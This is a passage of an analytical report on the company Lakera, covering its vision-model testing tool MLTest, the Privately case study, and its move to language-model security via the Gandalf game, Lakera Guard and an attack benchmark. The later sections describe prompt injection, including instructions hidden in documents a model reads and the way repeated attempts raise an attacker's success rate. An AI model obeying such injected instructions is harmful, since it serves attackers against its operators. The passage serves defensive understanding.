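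Accuracy on the corrupted images predicted accuracy on new data, but mostly because models that are good at ordinary images tend to be good at both. To remove this effect, the team fitted a line that predicted accuracy on new data from accuracy on ordinary images. Accuracy on the corrupted images explained little of the remaining variation. This is evidence against using robustness tests to choose between models with similar accuracy on ordinary images, but it is not conclusive, because the team measured accuracy rather than whether a model's answer changed.

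The best predictor was accuracy on real data from another new source. Lakera's validation set was this kind of data, since it came from a hospital outside the training set, but accuracy on it did not distinguish the two networks. Volhejn's example is therefore an exception to the usual pattern and a poor basis for a general rule.

More recent work suggests that the answer depends on the type of change. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested models that label every pixel of a street scene. They compared performance on artificially altered images with performance on real photographs taken in bad weather or at night. The overall correlation was 0.76, which the team considers strong enough to make artificial changes a reliable substitute. For individual conditions it varied widely:

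| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so a test named after a condition may not be the best test for it. Agnihotri and colleagues did not adjust for ordinary accuracy, so the overall figure may partly reflect that some models were better at everything.

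*CNS-Bench* (2025) reports that the ranking of models can change as an alteration becomes stronger, which a single average hides. MLTest's stress-test curves could show this, but its overall risk score could not. Alterations can also interact. In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) give the example of a lane detector that works with either fog or motion blur but fails when both occur together. Their method tests alterations one at a time and in pairs, then estimates the effect of combining three or four.

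The question was still open in August 2026, when *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) reported that several methods of training a network ranked differently on artificial corruptions than on natural shifts. This evidence is weak because two of the methods had only one run each on the corrupted images.

Ordinary accuracy can also mislead. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes research by Olawale Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo on datasets from WILDS and another collection. They found that models can rely on accidental cues in many of the datasets without scoring worse, so ordinary accuracy predicts performance on new data better there than it would in some real applications. In one set of chest X-rays, for example, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, and a model learned to rely on the tube. Robustness tests would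 probably miss this too, because a slightly blurred X-ray still shows the tube. MLTest's shortcut tests targeted this kind of problem, but none of the three experiments used them.

Overall, the research supports using robustness tests to find particular weaknesses, such as model B's sensitivity to noise. It gives much less support to Volhejn's advice to use them to choose the model that will generalise best, especially if the developer can get labelled images from another new source.

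### The Privately case study

Lakera's main published evidence from a customer is a case study from July 2022. In Haber (2022), *How Privately accelerated computer vision certification with Lakera*, the customer is a Swiss company whose product FaceAssure estimates age from a picture of a face. Privately used MLTest to find problematic images, decide what new data to collect and choose augmentations. Haber reports three results:

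- Privately had 80% fewer real-world failures.
- It obtained certification 77 days after integrating MLTest.
- Its development cycles became ten times faster, going from roughly two weeks to two days.

The last claim does not match its own figures. Going from 14 days to 2 is a sevenfold gain, or fivefold if two weeks means ten working days. The 80% figure is hard to assess because the announcement does not define a failure or give a starting rate. A fall from 10% to 2% and one from 1% to 0.2% are both 80% reductions. There was also no comparison with a team working without MLTest, and Privately would probably have made some progress in those weeks anyway.

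The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British certifier, tested FaceAssure for "Challenge 25", a policy under which shops ask for identification from anyone who looks younger than 25. ForHumanity's *Age Assurance Appendix G Age Check Certification Schemes* (2022), a review by a group that develops audits for AI systems, independently documents the certification. It reports that FaceAssure judged 18-year-olds to be under 25 with 95.69% reliability. The evaluation did not cover people under 18 or test for bias.

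The certificate therefore does not support Haber's statement that FaceAssure estimates the ages of minors with "industry-leading accuracy". It also cannot confirm that MLTest helped to remove biases, which Haber lists among its uses. Even for 18-year-olds, ForHumanity lists a better figure for at least one competitor, Innovative Technology, at 98.85%. If the two tests were comparable, FaceAssure made nearly four times as many errors.

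No known source other than Lakera supports the three headline figures. Biometric Update's *Privately first certified for voice biometrics for age estimation to UK regulations* repeats the 95.69% result without mentioning Lakera. The certifier's later documents, including the February 2024 *Privately SA Level 3 Certificate Of Conformity* for face age estimation, do not mention Lakera either, though a certificate would not normally list a developer's testing tools.

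## Why did Lakera turn to language models in 2023, and what carried over?

Lakera moved into language-model security after its staff built a game called Gandalf at an internal hackathon. One founder says the new product, Lakera Guard, came about because the game became unexpectedly popular and companies began asking for the protections behind it. No founder is known to have explained why Lakera moved away from MLTest. Guard and MLTest do different jobs, but some of the earlier ideas survive in Guard and in Lakera's later security benchmark.

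### From MLTest to Lakera Guard

The change took about eight months:

- 15 February 2023: Haber and Rojas-Carulla hosted a webinar on building computer-vision systems for practical use, according to Lakera's *Live vs. ImageNet*.
- April 2023: Lakera held a hackathon on the safety of large language models, and Gandalf came out of it.
- May 2023: Lakera released Gandalf to the public. In the same month, Rojas-Carulla published the Roboflow guide to MLTest.
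- August 2023: Lakera released a beta (trial) version of Lakera Guard.
- 12 October 2023: Lakera held its public launch and announced $10 million in funding, led by the Swiss investor Redalpine.

Gandalf is a free online game in which players try to talk a language model into revealing a secret password. The defences get stronger with each level.

Lakera Guard checks the messages that enter and leave a language model. It looks for prompt injection, which is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. It also looks for unsuitable content, made-up answers and leaks of personal data. When Guard flags a message, the customer's own software handles it, for example by refusing the request.

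Language models had already come up at the February webinar. Lakera's *Life vs. ImageNet Webinar* (2024) summarises a discussion of foundation models, which are large models that other developers adapt to their own tasks. Those developers need good ways to evaluate the model because they did not train it and do not know what it has learned. Lakera was then treating the new models as another testing problem, similar to the one MLTest addressed.

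The Roboflow guide is the last clearly dated sign of active work on MLTest, but Lakera did not drop the product straight away. On the day of the October launch, SiliconANGLE described Guard as the company's flagship and MLTest as a second product.

### The founding story in the launch release

In its press release for the launch, Lakera (2023) said that the founders saw the rapid rise of large language models, knew that existing security products would not meet the needs of AI, and "launched Lakera to fill this gap". As an account of the company's founding, this has the order of events wrong, because Lakera dates from February 2021 and had Privately as an MLTest customer by July 2022, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

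"Launched" may mean the public launch. According to the release, Lakera "formally launched today" and Guard is its "latest product", which implies an earlier one. Developers had also long come to Lakera for expertise, according to the release. The sentence is defensible on this reading, but it leaves out more than two years of work on computer vision, and MLTest does not appear anywhere in the release.

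The charitable reading does not fit the lead investor's account. Redalpine's *$10M funding for Lakera to tackle AI security* (2023) falsely states that the three founders saw the rise of language models and "founded Lakera to fill the gap in existing enterprise security solutions".

### Stated and likely reasons

Haber told The Secure Developer in 2023 that Lakera built Gandalf while its staff were learning about language models, "just like everyone else". He did not describe Gandalf as the start of a new business.

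Rojas-Carulla gave the fullest explanation in TestGuild's *AI and the New Era of Cybersecurity Threats with Mateo Rojas-Carulla* (2024). He said large companies were eager to use language models, and security was the main thing holding them back. Some of them saw Gandalf and asked Lakera for the protections behind it. Lakera at first told them this was a bad idea because Gandalf was only a game, but it recognised the need. It decided the most pressing problem was protecting applications while people were using them, and built Guard to do that.

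This explains why Lakera built Guard, but not why it would have neglected MLTest. Later accounts don't address this. In Citi Ventures' *Securing Gen AI*, an interviewer asked Haber what had inspired him to found Lakera. He talked about helping companies adopt generative AI safely and did not mention MLTest.

The size of the market is a likely reason. Rojas-Carulla told TestGuild that companies with AI at the core of their products, such as those in medical imaging, used to be relatively rare. These were MLTest's potential customers. After ChatGPT, he said, every company urgently wanted to use AI, which had been "really exciting for us at Lakera". He did not say this was why Lakera changed direction. Redalpine wrote more directly about the commercial appeal, describing a security market worth billions.

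The response to Gandalf probably mattered too. The game had more than half a million players by October 2023, and Volhejn, who ran the tumour-detection experiment with MLTest, later said that Lakera had not expected it to "gain this much traction".

It is harder to tell whether investors pushed for the change. Startupticker reported that the $10 million round closed early in 2023, which could mean investors committed their money before Gandalf existed. Nordic 9 dates the round to 7 June, which would have given them a few weeks to see how popular the game was. Lakera's wording, "earlier this year", fits either date.

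### How the two products differ

| | MLTest | Lakera Guard |
|---|---|---|
| When it runs | Before a release | During use, on each message |
| Where it runs | On the customer's infrastructure | At launch, as a cloud service |
| What it examines | A model and its dataset | Messages to and from a model, including documents the model reads |
| Main cause of failure | Natural variation, such as blur or poor lighting | People trying to make the model misbehave |
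| Result | Test results and a risk score | A flag that the customer's software can act on |

The division has exceptions. Guard also checks for made-up answers, which can occur without an attacker. Its later release notes list container versions, which suggests that customers can now run it themselves.

Mistakes also have different consequences. A false alarm from MLTest wasted some of an engineer's time, while one from Guard may leave a legitimate user without an answer, and any attack Guard misses reaches the model.

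Lakera could not simply apply MLTest's methods to this new task. A metamorphic relation links the correct answers for two related inputs. Such a relation could help test Guard, since a translation of a malicious message should normally be malicious too. But this only checks that Guard classifies both messages the same way. A detector that never flagged anything would pass every time, and someone would still have to decide whether the original message was malicious.

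That decision often depends on the application. Lakera gives the example of a bank's support chatbot whose instructions limit it to accounts, transactions and financial advice. If a user persuades it to write a haiku about chemistry, it has broken its instructions, but the same request to a general-purpose chatbot is harmless. The two cases can't be distinguished by any rule about altering the text, because the text is identical.

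Computer vision has a milder version of this problem. One example from the February webinar was a warehouse object that one customer might want labelled as a single box and another as a pallet of 500 boxes. But each MLTest customer could settle such questions in advance by labelling its own images.

An attacker who adapts creates a further difficulty. Fog does not change in response to a test, so a model that fails on 1% of foggy images should keep failing on about 1% of them if conditions stay the same. An attacker can keep trying until something works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

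P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is about 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure will probably do better.

A fixed set of test attacks also becomes less useful over time, because developers can block every attack in it and still miss new variations. Haber told The Secure Developer that attacks on Gandalf followed clear patterns but came in almost as many variations as there were attacks. He concluded that defending language models depends on continually collecting new data.

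Gandalf supplies much of that data. At the launch, Lakera said its database held nearly 30 million "attack data points" and was growing by more than 100,000 a day. According to Lakera, Gandalf's players submitted about 107,000 prompts a day on average, so most of the growth probably came from the game. These figures overstate the number of distinct, working attacks, because players repeat themselves and often fail. Lakera later gave Fortune a lower figure of tens of thousands of new attacks a day. Players are also trying to get a password, which is only one thing an attacker might want from a company's chatbot.

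### What carried over

Like MLTest, Guard needs no access to the model's internal workings, so customers can use it with models from many developers.

The founders also kept the idea of defining what a system is for. Haber told The Secure Developer that safety means building a system that suits its intended application, while security means stopping other people from interfering with that. German, he added, uses the same word for both. The host, Guy Podjarny, recalled that their first conversations had been about AI safety, with security as one part of it. His recollection suggests that Haber's interest in security predated Gandalf, though Podjarny is not a disinterested witness, since he co-founded the software company Snyk, whose co-founders invested in Lakera.

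Guard applies this idea through policies. Haber told Fortune that a company can, for example, forbid its chatbot to discuss competitors or reveal financial data. These policies resemble the operating limits of an aircraft, though a rule about conversation topics is much less precise than a maximum altitude.

Rojas-Carulla puts more weight on the differences. He told TestGuild that developers of an image-recognition system "understand very well what goes into the system", whereas a language model accepts almost any input and can do almost anything with it. The contrast is real, but he overstates how easy the older problem was. Developers who understood their inputs that well would have had little need for MLTest.

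Guard checks inputs during use, like the distribution-shift detector in Daedalean's landing system, and in that respect it is closer to the founders' aviation work than MLTest was. But Guard looks mainly for hostile inputs rather than unfamiliar ones. Neither Haber nor Kraft is known to have connected Guard to the aviation work.

### The AI Model Risk Index

Lakera later returned to testing models before deployment with its AI Model Risk Index, a benchmark that measures how well language models follow their instructions under attack. Each test gives a model a realistic role, such as customer support, and matching instructions. Some attacks come directly from the user. In indirect attacks, the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a support ticket.

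As with MLTest, scores run from 0 to 100 and lower is better. A model scores 0 if it resists every attempt and 100 if it fails every time. Lakera gives these results for two unnamed models:

| Type of attack | One model | Another model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct constraint evasion | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| Indirect output addition | 78.7 | 100.0 |
| Denial of AI service | 50.0 | 100.0 |

The simple averages are 70.9 and 89.0, so the model in the middle column does better overall. But a company whose chatbot reads no outside documents might sensibly choose the other model, which resisted direct attacks better. As in the Roboflow experiment, the separate scores are more useful than the overall one.

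The Index measures resistance to attacks, though, rather than stability under mild changes. Its scores depend on which attacks Lakera chose, so a stronger set would raise every model's score. Giving every model the same fixed prompts makes models easy to compare, although Lakera criticises benchmarks that do this. If Lakera adapts its attacks to each model, a difference in scores may partly reflect how much effort it put into attacking each one. Lakera does not explain in its announcement how it avoids this.

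### The sale to Check Point and the fate of MLTest

In July 2024 Lakera raised another $20 million in a round led by the investment firm Atomico, bringing its total to $30 million. Dropbox's investment arm took part, and Dropbox was also a customer. *How we use Lakera Guard to secure our LLMs* (McMillin, Wood and colleagues, 2024) describes how Dropbox chose Guard after evaluating several security products. Dropbox's account is better evidence of real use than Lakera's own announcements, though it is not fully independent.

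Check Point (2025) announced on 16 September 2025 that it had agreed to buy Lakera. Harme's (2025) *Check Point acquires Lakera to create AI security centre in Zurich* reports that the company planned to make Zurich its global centre for AI security. CTech's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* gives an estimated price, but Check Point later reported paying about $190 million in net cash. A net figure normally subtracts the purchased company's cash, but Lakera had raised only $30 million, so that cannot explain the whole gap.

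There is no good evidence that Lakera still offered or maintained MLTest in 2026. The last dated report describing it as a current product is a SiliconANGLE article from October 2023. Lakera now calls itself "The Real-Time AI Security Company" on its website, and its recent product documentation focuses on Guard.

Some traces of MLTest remain online, but it is hard to tell its status from them. Arias still invites readers to get started with it in minutes, and Lakera's Hugging Face profile still listed computer vision and model validation among its interests in June 2026, but these pages may simply not have been updated. Kraft's posts on testing vision models are dated as late as November 2024, but the dates on Lakera's blog are unreliable. Its summary of the February 2023 webinar is dated February 2024, yet places the event "last week". Lakera's public code repository for MLTest had only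 nine commits (saved sets of changes) and no releases in a copy from May 2025, but that does not show when development stopped, because Lakera distributed the program itself elsewhere. Lakera is not known to have announced the end of MLTest.
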